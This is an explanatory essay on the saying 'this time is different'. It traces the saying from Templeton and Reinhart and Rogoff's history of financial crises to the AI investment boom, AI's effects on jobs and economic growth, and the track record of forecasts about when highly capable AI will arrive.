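# "This time is different": the claim that old rules no longer apply, from financial crises to AI

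## The phrase and the history of financial crises behind it

"This time is different" is the claim that a past pattern will no longer hold. The phrase comes from finance, where investors use it during booms to justify prices that look too high by the old measures, and sceptics quote it back as a warning. Both uses have spread well beyond markets, and the phrase now appears regularly in arguments about artificial intelligence.

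The most familiar example is the United States in the years before 2007, when house prices doubled, share prices soared, and the country borrowed from abroad on a record scale. *This Time Is Different*, a history of financial crises by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff (2009), lists the reasons people gave for not worrying: globalization, the technology boom, a superior financial system, a better understanding of monetary policy, and securitized debt (loans bundled together and sold to investors). The US then had its worst financial crisis since the Great Depression, though most people had thought it could never have the sort of crisis that emerging markets have.

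The mood was similar in Britain, where Gordon Brown, as finance minister, repeatedly claimed to have ended "the violence of the repeated boom-and-bust cycles of the past". A reviewer of the book in The American Interest partly blamed the data that financial firms used to judge risk, which often covered less than five years. Such a short period can easily contain no crisis, so the risk of default looked tiny and insurance against it sold for very little.

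### Where the words come from

The saying is older than the book. Popik's *The four most expensive words in the English language* traces it to the *Miami Herald* of 24 February 1987, where a market watcher called Kern was already dismissing it, saying, "Actually, it's never different." Most people credit the fund manager John Templeton. The earliest newspaper attribution Popik gives is from an article in the Wilmington *Morning Star* of 7 March 1993 on whether the market was due for a fall, which quotes Templeton as calling these the four most "dangerous" words in the English language. In other versions they are the most expensive or most costly. A *Newsweek* columnist used the "dangerous" version in March 1995 to argue against letting commercial and investment banks merge. Fortune's *Most dangerous words in finance* (2012) reprinted the column after the banks had merged and run into trouble.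 The economist John Kay calls the line a "frequently rediscovered aphorism", which is probably the safest account of its authorship.

Templeton did write a version down, and it is more careful than the one people quote. The eleventh rule in *16 Rules for Investment Success* (Templeton, 1993), headed "Learn from your mistakes", criticises investors who say this time is different "when in fact it's virtually a repeat of an earlier ...". An investor following this rule would check whether the situation is a repeat, and might find that it is not, whereas the popular version rules out the claim altogether. Templeton had no objection to novelty as such, and argued under the last rule that the fall of communism and the reduced threat of nuclear war might open the most glorious period in the history of the US and Europe, and that share prices should rise accordingly.

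Templeton's essay first appeared in 1993, in the magazine *World Monitor*. Many websites date it to 1933, including A Wealth of Common Sense, in *Defining 'This Time is Different'*, and Firstlinks, in *Are these the four most-costly words in investing?*. That date is impossible, because the essay discusses the crash of 1987 and gives stock market returns up to June 1991. Somebody presumably mistyped a digit and others copied the mistake.

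The missing condition matters more than the date, because without that condition the saying can be used against any argument. A Wealth of Common Sense complains that anyone who suggests share valuations might stay above their old average gets the four words shouted back, and that the phrase has become a "defense mechanism".

### What Reinhart and Rogoff collected

Reinhart and Rogoff's book *This Time Is Different* covers 66 countries on five continents over eight centuries. Reinhart told an audience in October 2009 that the name was "meant to be an ironic title". The book defines the "this-time-is-different syndrome" as the firm belief that financial crises happen to other people, in other countries, at other times. People with this belief think they are smarter now and have learned from past mistakes, so "the old rules of valuation no longer apply". They also think the current boom, unlike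 earlier ones, rests on sound fundamentals, reforms, new technology and good policy.

To count crises over eight centuries one needs definitions that work for medieval coinage as well as for modern banks. Where numbers exist, Reinhart and Rogoff set thresholds:

- an inflation crisis is a year in which prices rise by 20% or more;
- a currency crash is a year in which a currency loses 15% or more against the dollar or another anchor currency;
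- a debasement is a cut of 5% or more in the metal content of coins, or the replacement of a ruined currency with a new one.

Studies of the period after the Second World War often define high inflation as 40% a year or more. Reinhart and Rogoff set the threshold at 20% because median inflation before the First World War was under 1% a year, and people used to such low inflation would have found far smaller jumps traumatic.

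No such series exists for banking crises, since many early banks had no traded shares and troubled banks hide their bad loans. The authors therefore date these crises by events. One is a run that ends with a bank being closed, merged or taken over by the state. The other, where there is no run, is the closure or large-scale rescue of an important institution that starts a string of others. They admit that this method can date a crisis too early or too late. The remaining kinds of crisis are government defaults on debts governed by foreign law and on debts governed by the country's own law.

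In a working paper that preceded the book of the same title, Reinhart and Rogoff (2008) found that nearly every country defaults repeatedly on its way from emerging market to advanced economy. The belief that this time is different keeps coming back because the big defaults are usually years or decades apart, long enough for policymakers and investors to conclude that the problem has gone away.

In the 1970s lenders felt safe lending to Latin America because commodity prices were strong, interest rates were low and skilled technocrats were in government. They also thought bank loans were safer than the bonds that had defaulted in the 1930s, because a bank with a large loan at stake had good reason to check how the borrower spent it. Then rich countries raised interest rates to fight inflation. The loans typically had rates that moved with short-term market rates, so interest payments jumped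 just as commodity prices collapsed. Mexico defaulted, followed by well over a dozen other emerging markets.

By the early 1990s money was pouring into the region again, now mostly through bonds. Reinhart and Rogoff note that investors, who had once thought bank debt safer than bonds, now thought bonds were safer. In the 1980s there had been few enough banks for debtor countries to force them into new terms. Investors reasoned that there were now too many bondholders to renegotiate with, so countries would hardly dare to default. Argentina had also fixed its currency to the dollar, "immutably". But Mexico's crisis came in December 1994, and in 2001 Argentina defaulted on more than $95 billion, at the time the largest default in history.

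In *The Aftermath of Financial Crises*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2009) averaged the economic damage from the severe banking crises for which they had good data. Most were recent: five in rich countries between 1977 and 1992, six in Asia in 1997–98, Colombia's in 1998 and Argentina's in 2001. They also included Norway's in 1899 and the US crisis of 1929.

| Measure | Average change | Length of the downturn |
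|---|---|---|
| House prices, after inflation | down 35% | 6 years |
| Share prices, after inflation | down 56% | 3.4 years |
| Unemployment rate | up 7 percentage points | 4.8 years |
| Output per person | down 9% | 1.9 years |
| Public debt, after inflation | up 86% | measured over 3 years |

The debt figure covers only crises since the Second World War and uses a slightly different list of countries. Most of the increase comes from tax revenue lost in the recession and from spending to fight it, rather than from bank rescues. The spreadsheet error that other economists found in 2013 was in a different Reinhart and Rogoff paper, "Growth in a Time of Debt".

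These averages cover only severe crises, so they measure how bad things get once a boom has ended in disaster, but not how likely the disaster was.

### Counting the booms that ended well

People say that this time is different, and then there is a crisis. The abstract of Rogoff and Reinhart's book comes close to saying that the claim is therefore always false. According to the abstract, experts keep claiming that the old rules no longer apply, and the book "proves that premise wrong".

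The evidence directly refutes one form of the claim, that rich countries are immune to banking crises. Reinhart and Rogoff found that these crises have historically been about as frequent in rich countries as in emerging ones, even counting only the period since the Second World War and including the crisis of the late 2000s.

But the general inference does not follow. Reinhart and Rogoff's list of beliefs comes from five episodes that all ended in a crisis. Such a list can show what share of crises followed a confident boom, but an investor in the middle of a boom needs to know what share of confident booms end in a crisis. These shares can be very different, just as every lottery winner bought a ticket but few ticket buyers win. Because the book starts from crises, it leaves out the booms that ended well. This problem is called selection on the outcome: studying only cases that ended one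 way hides how often similar cases ended otherwise.

The remedy is to identify the booms first and then check what followed. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) did this for American industries. The title refers to Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate in economics who doubts that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts. The paper examined US stock returns from 1928 to 2012 and picked out every case in which an industry's shares had returned at least 100% over two years and beaten the overall market by at least 100 percentage points. It defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more from any point in the next two years.

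They found 40 such run-ups. In 21 the industry crashed, and in 19 it did not.

That is a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurred in a reference class, the set of past cases with which one compares a new one. Here the reference class is the 40 run-ups, and 21 of them ended in a crash, a base rate of 53%. An ordinary industry had a 14% chance of crashing in an ordinary two-year period. A crash was therefore nearly four times as likely after a doubling, but still only slightly more likely than not. A historian who studied only the 21 crashes would have found a doubling before each one, and might have concluded that doublings always end in a crash.

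Software shows that a doubling in share prices is a poor guide to later returns. The industry appears three times among the 40 run-ups. Over the following two years, software shares returned another 128% after the 1978 run-up and another 42% after the 1992 run-up, but lost 36% after the one the paper dates to March 1999.

The odds also depend heavily on how steep the rise was. Greenwood and colleagues repeated the count with other thresholds. They also repeated it for industry sectors in other countries from 1987 to 2012, where the ordinary chance of a crash was 24%.

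| Minimum rise over two years | US run-ups | Share that crashed | Run-ups abroad | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

Even so, Fama was right about average returns. Over the two years after their prices doubled, the 40 industries returned about zero on average, the same as the market, because the ones that kept rising offset the ones that crashed. Betting against a boom was hard even for investors who correctly expected a crash, because prices in the 21 crash cases rose a further 30% on average, over about six months, before they peaked. Run-ups that ended in a crash more often had rising volatility, a lot of newly issued shares, a price path that steepened towards the end, and especially large gains among the youngest firms.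 Growth in the industry's sales did not help identify which booms would crash in the American data.

Goetzmann (2015), in *Bubble Investing*, asked the same question about whole national stock markets and got a much less alarming answer. His data cover 41 markets, some from 1900, and include those that wars and revolutions wiped out, since omitting them would make booms look safer than they were. In 72 cases a market at least doubled within a calendar year. Only three of these (Argentina, Austria and Poland) lost half their value or more in the following year, while six doubled again. Five years after the boom year, 11 of the 72 stood at less than half their level at the end of that year (15%, against about 6% for markets in general), and 19 stood at more than double.

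A doubling in one year is extreme, and counting only those cases leaves out the famous American booms of the 1920s and 1990s. Goetzmann therefore also counted markets that had doubled over three years. Of these, 4.6% halved in the next year, and 10.4% were worth less than half as much after five years. Goetzmann calls bubbles "booms that went bad", and most booms did not go bad. His favourite example for warning early sellers is the Casa di San Giorgio, a Genoese financial institution whose shares doubled in 1602 and did not fall back to their old level for some eighty years.

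One study gives 53% and another 5% or 10% partly because a country's stock market spreads its risk over many industries and swings less than any one of them. The studies also define a crash differently, which matters a lot. Goetzmann counts a crash when a market has lost half of the value it had when the boom was first counted. Greenwood and colleagues count one when prices fall 40% from any later point, including a later and higher peak. Software, for example, rose another 59% after March 1999, then fell 60% from the top, which left it about 36% below its March 1999 level. That is a crash by Greenwood's measure but not by Goetzmann's. Neither definition is wrong, since somebody who bought at the peak will care about the drop from the peak, while somebody who already owned the shares may care more about where they end up.

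The newest evidence leaves open whether a boom raises the risk of a crash in particular. Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, extended the industry test to 2024 and repeated it on data from 1871 to 1938. In both periods, prices were flat on average after a boom, much as Greenwood and colleagues had found. Crashes were more common than usual, but so were further booms. On this reading, an industry that has just doubled is simply volatile, and is more likely than most to move a long way in either direction. Greenwood and colleagues had found that larger run-ups made only crashes more likely. In their American data, the share of run-ups that gained a further 40% fell from 20% to 13% as the threshold for a run-up rose from 50% to 150%, and allowing for past volatility made little difference to the odds of a crash.

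More of the same data will probably not settle this soon, because there are few independent cases. Since 1792 the overall US market has doubled within three years in only 65 overlapping monthly windows, which may represent a handful of historical events. Goetzmann and colleagues write that precise odds from so few cases "should be treated as anecdote, not evidence". The 40 industry run-ups are better evidence, but they are not independent, since the 21 crashes among them fall into about eight clusters by date, with four industries in 1928–29 and five around 2000. These studies also measure prices, not what people said. Nobody has counted how often people said that this time was different, so a steep boom has to serve as a proxy for the claim.

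### What a claim of difference has to state

A base rate is a starting point. Someone who thinks a particular boom belongs with the 19 and not the 21 may well be right, but needs a more specific reason than "things have changed", which is always true. To be testable, a claim that this time is different must name the rule that is supposed to fail, the mechanism that made the rule hold in the past, and the change that disables the mechanism.

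The American belief before 2007 does badly on this test. The rule was that large increases in house prices and foreign borrowing tend to come before banking crises. Reinhart and Rogoff attribute this to debt. An economy that has borrowed heavily depends on its lenders' confidence and can collapse when they lose it. Securitization was the most concrete change offered as a reason the rule no longer applied, but it changed who held the loans while borrowing kept growing. Latin America's switch from bank loans to bonds had the same flaw, since it changed whom the countries would have to renegotiate with but left them just as dependent on foreign lenders.

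A claim that this time is different can also hold up, or at least deserve a fair hearing. Reinhart and Rogoff made such a claim themselves early in the crisis. The obvious precedent was the 1930s, when rigid exchange rates limited what central banks could do and many of them did little. By 2009 exchange rates were more flexible, which arguably left central banks freer to act, and some had already acted aggressively. Readers can check each part of this claim against the record: whether rigid exchange rates made the Depression worse, whether exchange rates had become more flexible, and whether central banks used the freedom. Reinhart and Rogoff still warned their readers against feeling cleverer than their predecessors. They pointed out that only a few years earlier, many people would have said that financial engineering had tamed the business cycle.

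## AI and the economy: investment, jobs and growth

Economists trying to predict AI's economic effects mostly look at earlier technologies. Krugman (2026) does the same in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, but admits that this is somewhat odd, since a transformative technology is new by definition. The old rules are that investors in past breakthroughs tended to lose money, that new work replaced the work machines took over, and that American income per person grew at about 2% a year throughout. AI could break one of these rules but not the others. For example, it could lose its investors a lot of money and still transform the economy, as the railways did.

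### Investment

In *Progress and peril* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by the world's central banks, compares the AI boom with four earlier ones: the canal mania of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the late 1920s, and the dot-com boom. The BIS says each of the earlier booms began with a real breakthrough and attracted more capital than commercial returns could justify, and that investment then fell and brought on a recession. The five largest hyperscalers, the cloud-computing companies that pay for most AI data centres, are set to spend over a trillion dollars on AI across 2025 and 2026. That is more than their earnings and spare cash can cover, and some have started to borrow.

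Like Reinhart and Rogoff's list, the BIS's contains only booms that ended badly, so it is more useful as evidence of why such booms fail. EconoFact describes two ways this can happen. People may take longer than expected to learn to use the technology, and something newer may replace it in the meantime, as railways replaced canals. Or the technology may work, but its investors cannot turn the gains into profits, as happened to many dot-com companies. The BIS adds a reason why firms might overspend even when they understand the risks. If firms expect only a few winners, each will spend heavily to be one of them, and together they can spend more than the prize is worth.

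In the memo *Is It a Bubble?* (December 2025), Howard Marks, co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree, gave reasons why AI may differ from the dot-com boom. Many dot-com companies had hardly any sales, whereas AI companies already sell products at scale and demand is growing fast. Much of the spending also comes from some of the most profitable companies in the world. In *AI Hurtles Ahead* (February 2026), Marks added that AI can increasingly do work by itself, so its makers can compete for the money that firms spend on wages, which is far more than they spend on software. Marks still did not rule out a bubble, and advised investors neither to put everything into AI nor to avoid it entirely.

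This answers the worry about slow adoption well, though some of the revenue is less solid than it looks. The BIS describes widespread "circular financing", in which chip makers and hyperscalers buy stakes in AI labs that commit to buying their chips or computing power. Part of the investors' money then comes back to them as sales.

Marks's reasons apply much less to the other worry, that competition will reduce profits. The economist Jason Furman explained the problem in a November conversation that Krugman (2026) published as *bubbel trubbel*. Google could win 90% of the search market, but little ties a customer to one AI model. A customer unhappy with the bill for Claude can ask Claude how to switch to ChatGPT. As models improve, older and cheaper ones also become good enough for most purposes.

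Furman nevertheless won't bet that AI is a bubble, mostly because of Tesla. In April 2017 Tesla's market value passed those of Ford and General Motors, though it made fewer than 100,000 cars and they made about ten million. Furman called this a bubble, but the shares have since risen by about 2,000% and would have to fall by more than 95% to return to their earlier price. Furman also worries about "small probabilities of infinity", meaning that even a small chance of one AI company coming to dominate the whole economy could justify an enormous valuation today. The argument is coherent, but it would justify almost any price, so an investor can't use it to tell when the price is too high.

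Marco Grotteria of London Business School and Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of Cambridge tried to measure the danger using 170 years of articles from *The Economist*. They used a language model to pick out, from some 796,000 articles, the roughly 468,000 that discussed financial markets in substance, and to score each one for signs of speculation (Wilkins, 2026, *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*). They then fed the scores into three statistical models, one of which gave a 97% probability that AI was in a bubble in September 2026. The index stood at 94% before the dot-com crash.

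The 97% figure should be heavily discounted. *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) notes that the other two models gave about 40%, and none of the three figures is the probability of a crash soon. The title of Grotteria and Othen's (2026) article on the work, *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, makes this easy to miss.

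Journalists also warn of bubbles all the time. According to a Financial Times summary quoted in *Business journalists and bubbles* (Roush, 2026), their articles imply, on average, a 20% chance of a major collapse within six months. That is about four times the historical rate, and the implied chance never falls below 12%. The researchers sensibly check whether the warnings are stronger than usual, but they had only 22 past bubbles for comparison, which is too few to produce a reliable 97% figure.

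Opinion shifted during 2026. In July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied that the chip boom would end soon and said "this time is different", as Fortune noted. When asked about a bubble in January, Owen Lamont of the investment firm Acadian answered "not yet". By November he saw a 70% chance that there was already an AI bubble, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *'70% chance' we're already in an AI bubble*. Lamont now sees all four of the warning signs he looks for. One is that companies are selling a lot of new shares, which Greenwood and colleagues also found more often in booms that ended in a crash.

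By then prices were already falling. In early November the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 5.52% in a day, its biggest drop in 19 months, according to Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026). On 8 November Krugman published an essay called "After the Bubble Bursts", but four days later, in the conversation with Furman, he was still "surprisingly uncertain" whether there was a bubble. In late November the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (2026) put Nvidia's shares about 48% below their peak. A rebound on 23 November lasted one day, according to The New Indian Express's *Wall Street's sugar high quickly disappears* (2026). On 4 December Nvidia's shares fell nearly 8%. Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026) attributes this partly to a report that OpenAI was falling behind its internal revenue targets.

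Greenwood and colleagues would count a 48% fall in a whole industry's share prices as a crash. But such a fall would not show that the investment was wasted, because that depends on what the data centres earn over the next several years. The news about OpenAI is probably more relevant there, since fast-growing revenue is the best of Marks's reasons.

### Jobs

People have feared since the Industrial Revolution that machines would leave them without work. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) reviews two centuries of such fears and finds that lasting mass unemployment never came. It argues that the machines of the early nineteenth century could do only a limited range of human tasks, and that they raised demand for other kinds of labour, such as mechanics to maintain them.

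Cheaper goods also sell in larger quantities. The economist James Bessen found that nineteenth-century machines automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth. The number of factory weavers in the US still grew, because people bought so much more cloth.

This rule applies to the whole workforce over the long run, and it was little help to the hand-loom weavers of northern England. Eric Hobsbawm's *The Age of Revolution* (1962) gives their average weekly wage in Bolton as 33 shillings in 1795, 14 in 1815 and less than 6 by the early 1830s. The power loom was only one cause of the fall, because too many people had also taken up hand weaving, which was easy to learn. Yet Britain still had around 40,000 cotton hand-loom weavers in 1850. The adjustment took longer than most people's working lives, so someone who started weaving in 1800 could have been right to fear the machines even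 though the economists were right about overall employment.

AI might break the long-run rule as well. When machines took over physical and routine work, people moved to work that needed more thought. The BIS points out that AI competes directly with human cognitive abilities, which may leave people with less other work to move to. In the past, a new technology created tasks that only people could do, at least for a while. If AI can learn the new tasks about as fast as people can, those tasks will create few jobs. The speed of the change also matters. A trade can shrink fairly painlessly over forty years, because older workers retire and young people choose other work, but five years is too short for that.

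So far there is little evidence of a break with the past. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, compared how Americans' occupations changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with how they changed after office computers and the internet arrived. It measured the share of workers who would have had to switch occupation to turn the old mix of jobs into the new one. In the October 2025 version of the study, *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, that share was only about one percentage point higher than over the same length of time during the internet's spread, and part of the shift had begun before ChatGPT came out. This is reassuring about the first three years but less so about the future, because AI systems that can carry out long tasks by themselves had barely reached most workplaces by then.

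The BIS likewise found no large-scale displacement of workers by mid-2026, but it did find early signs. More companies were telling investors that they planned to automate work, and in the American industries most exposed to AI, productivity grew faster and employment grew more slowly than in other industries.

Young workers are the most disputed case. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed American jobs was 19% below that of their peers, though their paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement". The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with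 little exposure to AI, a decline that AI is unlikely to explain.

The American and French results are more compatible than they seem, because a firm that is unsure how many people it will need can stop recruiting long before it dismisses anyone. That hurts people looking for a first job but hardly changes the total number of employees. The Canadian result is a problem for this explanation, because it suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, has reduced hiring of young people in general. The American comparison between more and less exposed jobs should remove much of that effect, but only if the weak economy hit both kinds of job equally. On the present evidence, AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start their careers, but nobody has shown that it has reduced employment overall.

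### Growth

American income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year since the late nineteenth century. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time without changing the trend for long. The BIS notes that no technology since the Industrial Revolution has permanently raised trend growth. A natural explanation is that growth depends on new ideas, which depend on how many people are available to think of them. A great invention gives those people better tools without increasing their number.

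Over the longer run, however, growth has accelerated enormously. For most of history, the world economy probably grew by about 0.1% a year. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson examines whether another acceleration could raise growth to 30% a year.

| Growth per year | Time for output to double | Where the rate comes from |
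|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 693 years | rough pace of the world economy over most of history |
| 2% | 35 years | US income per person since the late 19th century |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Davidson's threshold for explosive growth |

The comparison is loose, because Davidson's figure is for world output, which also rises with population. But it shows how much the choice of period matters. Growth of 30% looks absurd against the record since 1870, but someone who looks back ten thousand years will see that growth has already sped up more than tenfold, and might expect it to happen again. However, estimates of ancient output are largely guesswork, and growth stopped accelerating long ago in the richest countries. The long record is therefore not enough to show whether growth will speed up again unless there is also an explanation of what would cause it.

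Davidson argues that AI could restore a feedback loop that drove growth for most of history. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. The loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when families in richer countries began having fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra thinkers. If AI systems can do research, a richer economy could build more of them, and their ideas would make it richer still. This loop could also run faster, because building a data centre takes much less time than raising a child.

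According to the BIS's summary of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) argue that growth can go from a constant rate to one that keeps rising if AI becomes a close enough substitute for human labour. For example, if one doubling of output took 35 years and each later one took half as long as the one before, the second would take 17.5 years, the third under nine, and infinitely many doublings would fit within 70 years. Physical limits would stop this before then, but growth could be very fast for some time first.

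The main reply is that an economy depends on its weak links, the tasks that nobody can automate and without which other tasks yield little. The BIS cites Jones and Tonetti (2026) for this argument. For example, a drug company that can design a thousand medicines in a day still has to wait for clinical trials.

How much automating some tasks raises output depends on how easily one task can replace another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity below 1 means that tasks are poor substitutes. If the elasticity is 0.5 and all tasks are equally important, total output is 1 divided by the average of 1/*y*, where *y* is the amount done of each task. When *y* is 1 for every task, output is also 1. If AI can then do unlimited amounts of a share *s* of the tasks, 1/*y* shrinks to zero for those tasks. The other tasks, where *y* is still 1, contribute 1 − *s* to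 the average, so output can rise to at most 1/(1 − *s*). Automating half of all tasks therefore at most doubles output, and automating 90% raises it at most tenfold.

This limit applies when the amount of human work on each remaining task is fixed. If everyone whose tasks AI took over can move to the remaining ones, the limit rises to 1/(1 − *s*)², which is fourfold when *s* is 50% and a hundredfold when it is 90%. The limit is still finite, and how far it rises depends on whether people can actually change occupations, for example from accounting to nursing.

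Weak links are therefore a strong argument against endless acceleration, but they give little reason to expect growth to stay at 2%. If output doubled over twenty years, growth would average 3.5% a year, and if it rose tenfold, growth would average more than 12%. Either would be a clear break with the past century and a half. The formula also gives no limit once *s* reaches 100%, so the dispute about explosive growth is about whether AI and robots will ever do the last few per cent of tasks. Trammell and Korinek think that tasks still hold each other back in today's economies.

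The BIS adds that weak demand could limit growth. Workers who lose their wages buy less, and firms that expect fewer customers have less reason to automate the next task. In one of its scenarios, growth first rises and then falls below the old trend. This result depends heavily on how much the profits from innovation rely on ordinary consumers, which nobody knows. If rich owners or AI companies buy enough, demand may never become a problem.

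The 2% rule has not visibly failed yet. Studies of single tasks often find that AI saves 20 to 50% of the time, but the economy-wide estimates that the BIS collected put the gain in productivity growth at less than one percentage point a year. Weak links would produce such a gap, but it would also appear early on, before firms have reorganised their work around AI, so it gives little reason to favour either side.

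Rogoff, who co-wrote *This Time Is Different*, thinks that AI really is something new. He expects it to be "bigger than the printing press", but doubts that it will rescue public finances. One reason for doubt is that growth shrinks a government's debt relative to the economy only if it outpaces the interest on the debt, and in the BIS's model the productivity gains that raise growth also raise interest rates. In the BIS's most extreme scenario, the share of income that goes to workers also falls towards zero, so a government that relies on taxing wages could run short of money despite very rapid growth.

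## Forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive

Explosive growth would need AI that can do nearly everything people do. Researchers have been predicting such AI since the 1950s, and their predicted dates keep passing without it. The old rule here is that forecasts of imminent human-level AI fail. A forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability is called an AI timeline, and anyone who offers a short one has to explain why it should do better than the earlier forecasts.

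### The record since 1958

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, 29 years after the deadline. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1985 machines still couldn't do most jobs.

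The disappointment twice led to an AI winter, a period when funding and interest collapse after high expectations. The first came in the mid-1970s. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill, reviewing the field for a British research council, concluded that methods that worked on simple problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. The second began in 1987, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed. Many of these computers ran expert systems, programs built from rules supplied by human experts. These programs were expensive to maintain and failed in situations their rules didn't cover. Both times, methods that did well on small problems stopped working on bigger ones, which is probably the best explanation for the failure of the early forecasts.

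In "How We're Predicting AI" (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala searched a database of 257 predictions about AI, the oldest from 1950, and found 95 that gave a time for human-level AI. They reduced each to a single date, and more than a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the forecast. Experts' forecasts looked much like both amateurs' forecasts and forecasts that had already failed. A date about twenty years away is close enough to interest people and far enough off that few will remember to check it. The database includes only published predictions that someone later found, so it is better evidence about public predictions than about what most researchers expected.

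The long record of failed forecasts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because every forecast of a first-time event fails until the event happens. Forecasts of powered aeroplanes, for example, had always failed before 1903.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much a long wait should count. It treats each year as a trial with an unknown chance of success, and assumes at the start that every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* years without success, the chance of success within the next *m* years is then *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). AI research got its name at a conference in 1956, 70 years ago, so the rule gives 20/91, or about 22%, for the next twenty years. The rule leaves out everything else known about AI, including how much faster computers have become, so nobody should take the 22% very seriously. But it shows that seventy years of failure can't justify a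 forecast of "never", or even "not for a century".

The economist Robin Hanson applied the old rule to deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, in the December 2016 blog post "This AI Boom Will Also Bust". Hanson pointed out that excitement about automation had come and gone every few decades, and argued that most firms had little to gain because their data was messy and they had few problems on which an advanced method would do much better than simple statistics. This was a good argument about the AI of 2016, which mostly made predictions from a firm's own data. It applies much less to today's language models, which have already learned from an enormous amount of text before a firm buys access to them, and which can write the firm's software as well as analyse its sales. The boom could still end in a financial bust for other reasons.

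### Whether the present is a special time

In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, the writer Freddie deBoer objects more generally to the belief that one's own time is special. If humans exist for 300,000 years in total and a long life lasts 100, one lifetime covers 1/3,000 of human history, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the most important period fell within one's own. People are also inclined to think their own time special because they are living in it. deBoer accepts that a time can be special, but wants extraordinary evidence before believing it.

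Scott Alexander replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He corrected deBoer's arithmetic, which gave the share as 0.33%, but he mainly objected to the assumption that important events are spread evenly over time. That assumption suits asteroid strikes but not things that people do, because there are far more people now. About 7% of all humans who have ever lived are alive today, so an event equally likely to involve any of them has a 7% chance of involving someone now alive, which is about 200 times deBoer's corrected figure.

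For inventions, Alexander thinks economic growth is a better guide than either. World output has roughly tripled since deBoer was born. If each doubling counts equally, about 20% of all growth in history has happened in that time. Estimates based on productivity give about 15%. Since there have been two economic changes on this scale, the farming and industrial revolutions, Alexander doubles the 15% to get a roughly 30% chance of another within a given present-day lifetime.

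Alexander is clearly right that the number of years in a period is a poor guide to how many inventions to expect, since nobody would expect as many in a Stone Age century as in the twentieth. The 30% is much less well supported, because it rests on two events and on productivity figures that Alexander estimated by eye from a graph. Both writers agree that evidence can override a starting probability. Alexander gives the example of a baby born in Los Angeles. The chance of being born there is only 0.05%, but a baby who sees the Hollywood sign should be confident of being there. So neither number is enough to tell whether AI will transform the world soon.

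deBoer's later essay is easier to check. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer compares AI with the Human Genome Project, which many clever people expected to transform medicine quickly and which disappointed them. The essay also describes a plausible future in which AI companies' revenue lags, bigger computers stop producing better models, businesses lose interest and share offerings flop. deBoer never claimed that this would certainly happen. So far most of it hasn't: by the autumn of 2026 Anthropic had held a hugely successful share offering, and AI was solving famous open problems in mathematics. deBoer's strongest demand still stands, though. Cars and electric light changed American towns so much that anyone could see the difference by walking outside, and AI has not done that yet.

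### How recent forecasts turned out

Forecasts for the next year or two avoid the worst fault that Armstrong and Sotala found, because they can be checked while people still remember them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of such forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

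| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
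| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| First AI solution to a maths problem as famous as the Millennium Prize problems | about 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters but still guessed far too low on both tests. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a sensible way to allow for the past, but it produced a large error because the faster pace continued.

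Other records show that forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers in a survey with the results at the end of that year. Respondents expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the actual best was 40.7%, but their forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed 352 AI scientists' predictions for 32 milestones six years after they were made, and judged them about right overall.

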